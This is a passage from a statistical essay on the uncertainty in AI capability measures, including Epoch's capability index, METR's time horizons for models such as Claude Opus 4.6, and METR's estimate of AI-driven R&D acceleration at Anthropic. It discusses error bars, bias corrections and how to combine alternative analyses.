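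S is the model whose scores conflict. If each test has 100 questions, the two implied capabilities are about three standard errors apart, a gap that chance would produce about once in 400 cases. With the tests' difficulties and slopes held fixed, the best-fitting capability for S is 2.58. This is much closer to 2.6, the value implied by the hard test, than to the halfway point. Near 2.6, the hard test's score changes about five times as fast as the easy test's, so lowering the estimate would quickly create a large error on the hard test. The fitted value predicts 90% on the easy test and 58% on the hard one, so nearly all the disagreement appears as a 10-point shortfall on the easy test.

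### What the residuals contain

When Ho and colleagues predicted scores held out of the fit, the typical residual (the gap between the actual and predicted score) was about 10 percentage points. Sampling error alone would be that large only on a test of about 25 questions, so most of the disagreement must have other causes, possibly differences in harness or skill.

Some direct evidence suggests that models have different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, the formula predicts too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimize for different things. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data,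 which found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in scores. One is close to general capability, and he named the other "Claudiness", for a profile of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

A model with only one capability number leaves such a profile in the residuals, where it looks like noise. Suppose the easy test in the example is about images and the hard one is about code. Then 2.58 is a fair guide to how well S codes but a poor guide to how well it reads diagrams, and adding more questions to either test would not change that. The mix of benchmarks also affects the ranking, since adding coding tests to the index would tend to raise the Claude models.

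Shared skills also make the interval too narrow. If a model's residuals on four coding tests have a correlation of 0.5, those tests count as only 1.6 independent ones under the design-effect formula. An analyst can check for this by sorting the residuals by developer and by subject. If they show a pattern, separate scales for code, mathematics and vision will be more informative than one scale with a wider error bar. Epoch AI wrote in a reply under its introductory post that it was working on letting users choose a subset of the benchmarks for purposes like this.

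The logistic curve is a further assumption, and it is barely tested by the data. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about equally well (R² of 0.87, against 0.86 for the logistic curve). But the two curves imply different capability gaps between the same scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75 units on the logistic curve and a rise from 50% to 55% is 0.20, while on the straight line the two rises are equal. The order of the models would hardly change, but a claim that one release was twice as big an advance as another could depend on the choice of curve.

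### Error bars on the scale

Ho and colleagues draw an error bar around one model's estimated capability by moving the estimate until the fit's total loss, which is mostly squared error, has risen by 5%. The bar shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate. It isn't a confidence interval, because the 5% threshold isn't tied to a coverage rate.

Epoch's fit has 1,324 scores and 253 free parameters. As a rough comparison, in an ordinary least-squares fit of that size, with independent errors and all other parameters fixed, a 95% interval would end where the loss had risen by about 0.4%. A 5% rise would correspond to about seven standard errors, so on these assumptions Epoch's bars are several times too wide for 95% intervals. A model's bar also depends on irrelevant data. If Epoch added badly fitting scores for other models, the total loss would grow, 5% of it would be a larger amount,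 and the model's bar would widen even though its own results were the same.

The error bars also don't allow for a benchmark being harder than estimated, because they are calculated by varying one model's capability while holding the benchmark difficulties fixed. An error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty would affect every model that depends on that benchmark.

The paper estimates that capability rose by 0.55 units a year among models that set a new record when they came out, with a conventional 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The width of the interval comes from the scatter of those models around a straight line, and it doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

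### Benchmarks that developers report

Training on public benchmarks and selective reporting would also raise a model's estimated capability on the joint scale, and Ho and colleagues looked for both by splitting the benchmarks into two groups. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. The benchmarks that none of the eight had reported were mostly recent and hard, so they kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later to make the two groups similar in difficulty. That left nine optimized-for benchmarks, which they compared with the ten benchmarks in the other group that had the most results.

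Ho and colleagues then estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group of benchmarks. The two fits need a shared anchor, but a benchmark normally belongs to only one group. They therefore used each benchmark in turn as the anchor, adding it to the group that lacked it, and averaged the results.

Measured capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. At 0.55 units a year, that is about two and a half months of progress. The paper gives the figure as a sixth of a year, or two months, which fits the faster rate of 0.69 units a year it finds after April 2024.

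To test whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeated the comparison with random splits, 100 for each anchor. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so a random split produced a gap at least as large about a fifth of the time. Random splits are the right comparison because any two sets of about ten benchmarks will disagree somewhat, and a test based only on the number of questions would not have accounted for that.

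The result is not significant, but the test could not have detected a modest effect. If gaps from random splits are roughly normal, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that a gap would need to be about 0.20 to 0.25 units to reach significance. That is four to six months of progress, so the data are compatible with both no inflation and several months of it. The grouping is also crude, because training on programming problems in general would raise scores on reported and unreported programming tests alike, without producing a gap between them.

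### Models of single tasks

Ho and colleagues use overall scores, which lets them include benchmarks that never published results for each question. But the weights then depend on how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. They point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Item-response models avoid this problem by giving each question or task its own difficulty.

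Nguyen and Fithian fitted such models to METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced that straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can rise steeply in some places and slowly in others. All the AIs share one spline, f. In the fuller of their two models, the success rate p of an AI with ability a on a task that takes a person time t satisfies

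log(p/(1 − p)) = a − βθ, where θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect.

Here θ is the task's difficulty. The family effect allows a whole family of tasks to be harder than expected from the time humans take, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The model also allows the results of repeated runs of one AI on one task to be correlated, which is necessary to fit METR's data. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the AI–task pairs would have all successes or all failures, but 83% do.

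To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model on four of them and scored its predictions for the fifth. Keeping families whole prevents a model from scoring well because it was fitted to near-copies of the test tasks. Their baseline was a version of METR's curve that gives every AI the same slope. This version had already predicted better than METR's original on 11 of 12 measures. Based on the point estimates, both spline models did better than the baseline on all 12. The improvement came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

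The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. So in METR's suite, a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less new ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch also widens the error bars. In this model the horizon is roughly the time at which f equals a/β. An error of e in a/β moves the logarithm of the horizon by e divided by the steepness of f, so where the curve is one-fifth as steep, the interval for the horizon is five times as wide on the log scale. A straight-line fit misses this because its steepness is the same everywhere. For some AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's published 95% intervals. METR's bootstrap holds the shape of the curve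 fixed, so its intervals don't account for errors in that shape.

For the strongest AIs, the spline models and the baseline nearly match. This is reassuring about recent horizons, but we can infer little from it about tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours, where the relationship could become flat or steep again.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability estimates, after rescaling, match METR's horizons almost exactly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than the spline model's own horizons match them. METR's number may therefore work better as a measure of general ability on the suite than as a literal task length. A measure of general ability is enough for comparing two models, but someone deciding whether to delegate a ten-minute job needs the literal task length.

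*BRIDGE* (2026) finds a simpler relationship between task length and difficulty. It fits an item-response model across several benchmarks, with a difficulty and a slope for each task, and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It uses that line to infer human times for benchmarks that have no human timings, and finds that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. The two studies can be reconciled, because a straight line can fit well over a range from seconds to many hours and still be wrong over a short stretch in the middle. The inferred times are at risk if a new benchmark's tasks lie in a flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with human time, because model performance then contains almost no information about whether the tasks take a person 2 minutes or 30.

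### When two indices agree

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's horizons. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that both had measured, tested it on the rest, and obtained an R² of 0.85. The median for single benchmarks was 0.62, among the 18 with enough data. The resulting conversion is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

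The conversion gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. An error of just 0.1 units in C changes the horizon by a factor of 1.45.

This agreement does not amount to two fully independent confirmations, because the indices have similar limitations. Epoch AI said in the same reply that METR's tasks were not among the inputs to the ECI at the time. But Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that can be graded mechanically as success or failure, which would leave messy work out of both indices. Both also describe a model with one number and a logistic curve. If developers improve fastest on work that a program can grade, both indices will rise together, and their agreement will not be evidence of progress on other work.

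Two indices can also have a high correlation just because both go up with release date, since later models tend to do better on almost every test. A more demanding check is to subtract each index's trend over time and see whether models above the trend on one index are also above it on the other.

Claims of acceleration need the same caution. Ho and colleagues find that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's 2025 paper had found a similar change, in which the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four. Progress on a third index, which Anthropic calculates for its own models, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But when Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of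 the time on average. Agreement with another index makes a false alarm less likely, but how much less depends on whether both results come from the same new models and the same kinds of test.

### Redrawing whole benchmarks

Resampling whole benchmarks shows how much an estimate depends on which tests are in the collection. Model S is an extreme case. With 100 questions in each of its two tests, sampling error alone gives its capability a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 2.7. Resampling the two tests with replacement, as METR's bootstrap does with task families, gives 2.2 in the quarter of draws that contain only the easy test and about 2.6 in the rest. The resulting interval of 2.2 to 2.6 extends below the first one.

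Ho and colleagues did something similar for the trend, refitting everything 100 times with a random share of the benchmarks dropped each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, and the 95% range was 0.43 to 0.64, almost as wide as the original interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The two ranges describe different errors, so one does not confirm the other. If the errors are independent, combining them gives about 0.40 to 0.70.

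Even that depends on the share of benchmarks dropped, which the paper does not give. Leaving out half of them produces about the right spread for an error bar, but leaving out a fifth produces only about half the right spread, because the reduced collections overlap heavily. If the share was a fifth, the combined interval would be about 0.31 to 0.79 units a year, more than twice as wide as the published one.

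For a single model, an analyst can run the same kind of bootstrap with the 38 benchmarks at the top level, refitting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes after each draw. The analyst must rescale each refit so that two reference models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, keep their original values, because the scale would otherwise change whenever a draw left out the anchor benchmark. To compare two models, the analyst should record their difference in each draw, as with two horizons. Like random effects, this procedure treats the benchmarks as a sample from a larger population.

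When bootstrapping, the analyst should resample benchmarks that overlap heavily as a group, but this can leave few groups to resample. The average model in Ho and colleagues' data has about seven scores. If four come from coding tests, two from mathematics tests and one from another kind of test, the model has only three groups. A bootstrap on three groups is unreliable, so the analyst should show the capability estimated from each group.

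## Widening the interval for choices made in the analysis

A bootstrap redraws the data and repeats the same calculation each time, so its interval shows how much the answer depends on chance in the data. It doesn't show what a different, equally reasonable calculation would have given. Reasonable calculations usually agree when data are plentiful, but they disagree when an AI model solves nearly everything in a test, because the estimate then depends on a part of the curve that few tasks constrain.

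METR examined the problem in a note of 20 March 2026. Most of its examples concern Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was then the longest METR had measured. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### A mistake in every redraw

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program did not simply choose the horizon h and slope β that fitted each model's results best. It maximized

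10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β².

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve predicts the successes and failures. The second term is a regularization penalty, which analysts often use to stop a curve from following noise. Here it was a mistake because it favored small values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. METR has since raised the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

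A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so the data determine the upper part of its curve best. Suppose they show that a model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then

h = 2 × 2^(log 4/β) hours,

which is 6.6 hours if β is 0.8 and 7.9 hours if β is 0.7. For a weak model the data determine the lower part of the curve, and flattening it shortens the horizon instead. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

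The bootstrap did not reveal the problem because every resample used the same penalty. A 20% change is small compared with intervals that often extend by a factor of two in each direction, but those intervals are wide because of the choice of tasks. METR had not widened them to account for a faulty formula.

### Other curves for the same data

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and these failures have a large effect on the fit. If the curve gives a failure a 0.1% chance, that failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure with a 50% chance. Maximizing the likelihood therefore produces a flatter curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model.

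To show how much this matters, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then fitted about a dozen alternatives. One gave every AI model the same slope. Another multiplied predicted success rates by 0.995 so that none reached 100%. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimized squared errors, or dropped the formula and averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Across recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Nguyen and Fithian's splines relax the same assumption in another way, and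 they mainly changed the horizons of weaker models.

METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time, refitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. The common slope did best on both error measures, and it puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 8.4 hours. METR suggests that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit. This is a good but not decisive reason to doubt the 12-hour figure, because the original logistic curve predicted nearly as well. The comparison also averages over all models and task lengths, so it provides little evidence about one strong model on tasks of 8 to 12 hours.

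### Public tasks and recorded lengths

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 have public descriptions or solutions, which a developer could have included in training data. METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems on which the model did far better than its predecessor.

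If Claude Opus 4.6 had learned the solutions to the public tasks in training, the private tasks would give the better estimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR therefore considers the high scores legitimate and the 40% drop an example of how much a few tasks can matter. If METR is right, the bootstrap already covers most of this uncertainty because it resamples the tasks, and an analyst who added it again would count it twice.

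The recorded task lengths also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With errors that large, the longest recorded lengths are probably too long on average. If the suite contains more 10-hour tasks than 40-hour tasks, a task recorded at 20 hours is more likely to be a 10-hour task that somebody did slowly than a 40-hour task that somebody did quickly. The strongest models' horizons depend heavily on the longest tasks, so those horizons are probably too long as well.

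A simple check is to reduce every task length above eight hours to exactly eight. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which suggests that they are not long merely because a few task lengths were greatly overestimated. The cap doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task that METR has recorded as taking six.

### Correcting for noise with SIMEX

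SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it. METR applied it to the task lengths as follows.

1. Estimate the noise already present. METR assumed that errors multiply the true length. On a natural-log scale, it gave them a standard deviation of 0.78/√n for a task with n successful human attempts, and 1.05 for a task whose length a researcher had estimated. It treated the very shortest tasks as exact.
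2. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ, as a multiple of the existing variance. At λ = 1, the total variance is twice what it was.
3. Create 200 copies of the data with that much extra noise and fit the horizon to each copy.
4. Repeat this for several values of λ, then fit the curve (horizon with extra noise)/(observed horizon) = exp(γλ) to find γ.
5. Extrapolate to λ = −1, where the total variance is zero. The corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by exp(−γ).

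For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. That corresponds to a γ of 0.45, so doubling the noise variance raised the horizon by 57% on the fitted curve. Single simulations varied much more, with 95% of the results at doubled noise variance lying between no change and an increase of 150%. If the existing noise had an effect in that range, the corrected horizon could be anywhere from 4.8 to 12 hours.

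The extrapolation is the weakest step because no dataset has less noise than the real one, so nothing tests whether the exponential curve continues to λ = −1. SIMEX also assumes that errors in different tasks are independent, and it cannot detect a shared error, such as one caused by testers who all work slowly.

METR combined the correction with several curves. The uncorrected values below follow from its corrected values and percentage changes.

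| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The correction brings the curves much closer together. Before it, separate slopes gave 12 hours and a common slope gave 8.4; after it, the two estimates differ by 13 minutes. The effects of correcting for noise and using a common slope therefore overlap. An analyst who applied the 30% reduction for a common slope and then the 36% reduction for noise would get 5.3 hours, but fitting both together gives nearly eight. It is therefore safer to rerun the analysis with several changes at once than to measure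 each effect alone and combine them.

### When the alternatives point the same way

Most of these alternatives lower the 50% horizon. METR points out that estimates from reasonable alternatives generally stay inside its published intervals, but this can happen even when an interval is centered on the wrong value. On a log scale, the noise correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's estimate by about one standard error, with the standard error inferred from the lower half of the interval. A bias of that size reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to about 83%.

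When estimates from alternative analyses scatter evenly around the published one, widening the interval is sensible. When they fall mostly on one side, the analyst should move the estimate or extend the interval on that side only.

One reanalysis gives a reason not to apply the full downward shift. METR's task lengths come from successful human attempts, so they probably understate the length of tasks that several people failed. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Multiplying the SIMEX result for Claude Opus 4.6 by that increase would give a horizon of 9.8 to 11.2 hours and reverse much of the shift. The two corrections use the same human timings and may interact, so this range is only a rough guide.

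The same reanalysis considered a shared error in the human timings of a factor of 2.3 either way, which is larger than the effect of any curve METR tried. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short relative to the easy ones. That could change even the growth rate of horizons, which otherwise barely moved.

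### Combining the analyses

An analyst can combine the results in several ways. The table applies them to the published analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 and the one with the SIMEX correction. The calculations use the assumptions that both analyses have the same relative error and that each side of the interval is half of a normal distribution on the log scale.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
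| Published analysis alone | 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Corrected analysis alone | 7.6 h | 3.2 to 42 h |
| Envelope of the two | none | 3.2 to 66 h |
| Extra variance around the published estimate | 12 h | 3.5 to 82 h |
| Average with equal weights | 9.6 h | 3.6 to 56 h |

The envelope runs from the lowest limit of any analysis to the highest. It needs no weights, and it makes an inconvenient result hard to hide. But one bad analysis can set an end of the interval, and adding analyses can widen the envelope but never narrow it. A dozen curves, each fitted with or without the public tasks, the eight-hour cap and the noise correction, make 96 combinations. Nobody can state a coverage rate for their envelope without knowing how the analyst chose what to include.

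Adding variance is also simple. If s is the statistical standard error and v is the typical effect of an analysis choice, both on the log scale, the total standard error is √(s² + v²). This works well for an error that could go in either direction, such as the shared error in the human timings. It works badly for noise in the task lengths. Setting v to the size of the SIMEX shift, as in the table, raises the upper limit from 66 hours to 82, even though the SIMEX analysis gave a lower horizon.

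An average lets the estimate move. If analysis j gives estimate yⱼ with standard error sⱼ and has weight wⱼ, with the weights adding to 1, the combined estimate is ȳ = Σwⱼyⱼ and

variance = Σwⱼsⱼ² + Σwⱼ(yⱼ − ȳ)².

The first term is the average statistical variance and the second is the spread between analyses. Pooling more independent sources shrinks the error of the mean. Here all the analyses use the same data, so running ten instead of two doesn't shrink the error, and the formula doesn't divide by the number of analyses. In the example, averaging widens the interval only slightly, from a 13-fold range to a 16-fold one. More importantly, the whole interval shifts down, with its center falling by about a fifth.

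Weighting the analyses equally is a judgment call. The analyst could instead weight them by predictive fit, with each weight proportional to the exponential of the analysis's log-likelihood on held-out data. An analysis whose log-likelihood is higher by 3 would then get about 20 times the weight. This method is better suited to choosing between curves than between datasets. A noise-corrected curve describes how success depends on a task's true length, but the held-out test uses the recorded length, so the noise-corrected curve could score worse even if it is correct.

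Predictive fit also can't settle questions about a range with no data. In a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results posted on a forum, four different shapes of progress over time fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Predictive fit is more useful for describing a trend within the data, and Epoch AI used it to compare trend shapes on four measures of capability. On three of them, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed both a one-off jump and progress two to three times as fast as that of other models.

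None of these methods should include an analysis that is known to be wrong. METR was right to replace the regularized fit instead of averaging it with the corrected one. For the remaining choices, an average seems the best basis for a single figure. I would be reluctant to give the SIMEX correction full weight when its size is so uncertain and failed human attempts point the other way, 

so the equal weights in the table are a reasonable compromise. They give about 10 hours, with an interval from 3.6 to 56, and METR could print the private-task result of 7 hours 11 minutes beside it.

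### Horizons at 80% reliability

Separate reporting is the better choice when analysts disagree about what they are estimating, as they do for the 80% horizon. METR reads this figure off the same logistic curve as the 50% horizon, with the formula

80% horizon = h × 2^(−log 4/β).

The curve has no separate parameter for the 80% point. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought. It adds that a spline that can only fall as tasks get longer would be better, but that it wanted a method people could easily understand.

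The Bayesian reanalysis disputes the 80% horizons because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. It estimates that one standard deviation of unexplained difficulty has the same effect as making a task 4.7 times as long. "80% success" can therefore mean success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or the average success rate over all tasks of that length. Suppose a model has a 98% chance on an easy task, 80% on an average one and 25% on a hard one, equally spaced in log-odds. Its average success rate is 68%, so it averages 80% only on shorter tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes.

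A statistician who does some work with METR replied that the second definition is the right one, but that another Bayesian model using it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The results probably differ because of how the models treat tasks that no human had completed under timed conditions. The reanalysis treats the estimated lengths of those tasks as exact, so errors in the estimates look like real differences in difficulty and lower the 80% horizon. The statistician's model handles those tasks separately. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human timings, as the statistician recalled, so this choice could make a large difference to the results.

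No average of 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes would help someone who wants to delegate work. An evaluator should first choose the definition, which for a random task of a given length is the average over tasks. The remaining disagreement then comes from noise in the human times, which more timings would reduce.

### How much faster is Anthropic's progress?

Analysis choices also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after its staff spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing employees. The main measurement takes Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and divides its growth rate since October 2025 by its earlier rate. For example, an index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30 has a ratio of 2 (Thomas, *Claude aide Anthropic à développer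 ses prochains modèles*).

The result, the 1.9 quoted earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), depends on which models are included. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October.

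According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the ratio of Anthropic's recent rate of improvement to its earlier rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analysis choices. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The earlier rate affects the ratio as much as the recent one does. If Anthropic's true earlier rate was a quarter higher than the measured one, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5 with no change in recent progress.

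METR concludes overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. METR presents this range as a subjective judgment and gives it no coverage rate, although thezvi calls it a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, shows that the team still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence and that most members held the "around twice" view.

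The judgment included factors that no formula for the index covers. The estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, or because the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said they worked about 12 times as fast with the latest internal model.

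A rough calculation gives a similar range. Suppose the alternatives, which run from 1.1 to 2.9, span about two standard deviations each way on the log scale. Adding their variance to the statistical variance gives a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.4, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would be about an 85% interval. The calculation is only a rough guide because the alternatives are not a random sample of possible analyses.

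Readers can examine the statistical interval to some extent, but they cannot properly check the judgment METR used to widen it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### An estimate close to a threshold

Anthropic has used a factor of 2 as a dividing line for the speed-up from AI. Its public risk report in August 2026 described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative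 than "less than two".

Widening the interval hardly changes the chance that the ratio is above 2, because the estimate of 1.9 is already close to 2. If we treat the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 as a distribution of belief centered on 1.9, that chance is about 37%. With the wider interval from the rough calculation, it is 43%. The chance that the ratio is above 3 changes much more in proportion, rising from about 0.2% to 6%. A policy with a second threshold at 3 would therefore depend heavily on the allowance for analysis choices.

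Even if sampling error were the only problem, METR would need about 37 times as much data of the same kind to distinguish 1.9 from 2 at the usual 95% level.

A company therefore has to decide in advance whether the burden of proof lies in showing that a threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't. Anthropic has not crossed the threshold if the whole interval must lie above 2, but it has if the interval only needs to include 2. A rule that weighs the harm from each kind of error falls between these two. With a 43% chance of a crossing, this rule favors acting if missing a real crossing would do more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For safety measures against severe risks, that condition seems easy to meet.

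Whether the threshold has been met also depends on what is supposed to have doubled. Anthropic's statement in August was about how much AI speeds up its research, while the ratio of 1.9 covers benchmark progress from every cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI's own contribution would be a factor of about 1.7, but neither of METR's ranges describes the error in that figure.

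These ambiguities help explain why people who read much of the same evidence described it differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, writing that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

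## How the interval should change as data accumulate

When an interval is too wide to use, how much it will narrow with more data depends on the kind of data, because extra runs, extra tasks and extra sources reduce different parts of the error.

### What each kind of data reduces

For k sources with n tasks each and K runs per task, the earlier variance formulas combine into

expected squared error of the average = (1/k) × [τ² + (Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)/K)/n] + b².

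Here b is an error that all the sources share, such as human timings that are too long in every source. Extra runs shrink only the p(1 − p) term. Extra tasks shrink that term and Var(p), which comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Extra sources shrink every term except b², which more data can't reduce.

Suppose three sources each run 100 tasks eight times, for a total of 2,400 runs, with the variances used before (0.15 between tasks and a mean p(1 − p) of 0.10). The sources share a bias of 3 points, and their true values have a spread of 7 points. The evaluator has the budget to double the number of runs.

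| Use of the second 2,400 runs | Standard error | Typical error with the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 points | 5.5 points |
| Twice as many runs per task | 4.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Twice as many tasks per source | 4.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Twice as many sources | 3.3 points | 4.5 points |

Adding new sources helps most, but building three of them costs far more than doing 2,400 runs. A published interval would normally reflect only the middle column. Even with unlimited sources, the typical error would be 3 points, although the interval would have almost no width.

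### Adding a fourth source

In the pooling example, three sources put a model's horizon at 1.0, 2.0 and 3.5 in base-2 logarithms of hours, each with a standard error of 0.4. The Hartung–Knapp interval was ±3.13. A fourth source with the same standard error can move that interval in either direction:

| Fourth source | Pooled horizon | Estimated τ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 hours | 1.19 | ±3.13 (31 minutes to 39 hours) |
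| 2.2, or 4.6 hours | 4.5 hours | 0.95 | ±1.6 (1.5 to 14 hours) |
| 6.0, or 64 hours | 8.7 hours | 2.14 | ±3.5 (48 minutes to 96 hours) |

Adding a fourth source lowers the t multiplier from 4.30 to 3.18 and increases the divisor of the variance from three to four. Those two changes alone would narrow the interval to ±2.0. A fourth source at 2.2 narrows it further by lowering the estimated spread, while one at 6.0 raises the estimated spread enough to widen the interval overall.

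The fourth source widens the interval only if it reports more than about 46 hours or less than about 26 minutes, a factor of ten from the pooled value. When sources are normally distributed and equally precise, a fourth source widens the interval about 15% of the time.

A model with fixed, known variances can only narrow. If V is the variance of the pooled mean and s is the new source's standard error, then

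1/V(new) = 1/V(old) + 1/(s² + τ²).

This formula doesn't use the new source's estimate. With τ² fixed at 1.42, the normal interval shrinks from ±1.42 to ±1.23 whether the fourth source's estimate is 4.6 hours or 64. If it is 64, the pooled interval would run from 3.7 to 21 hours, even though the sources would then disagree by a factor of 32. It is a mistake to treat τ as known when it was estimated from three numbers, because a fourth number is evidence about τ as well as about the average. Fixing τ² is reasonable when there is plenty of separate evidence for it, as there may be after many earlier models have taken the same tests.

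The interval should narrow on average as data accumulate. In a Bayesian analysis with finite variances, the current variance equals the expected variance after new data plus the variance of the updated estimate, so the expected variance can't exceed the current one. An evaluator who expects the next source to widen the interval should therefore widen it now.

### More long tasks: from TH1 to TH1.1

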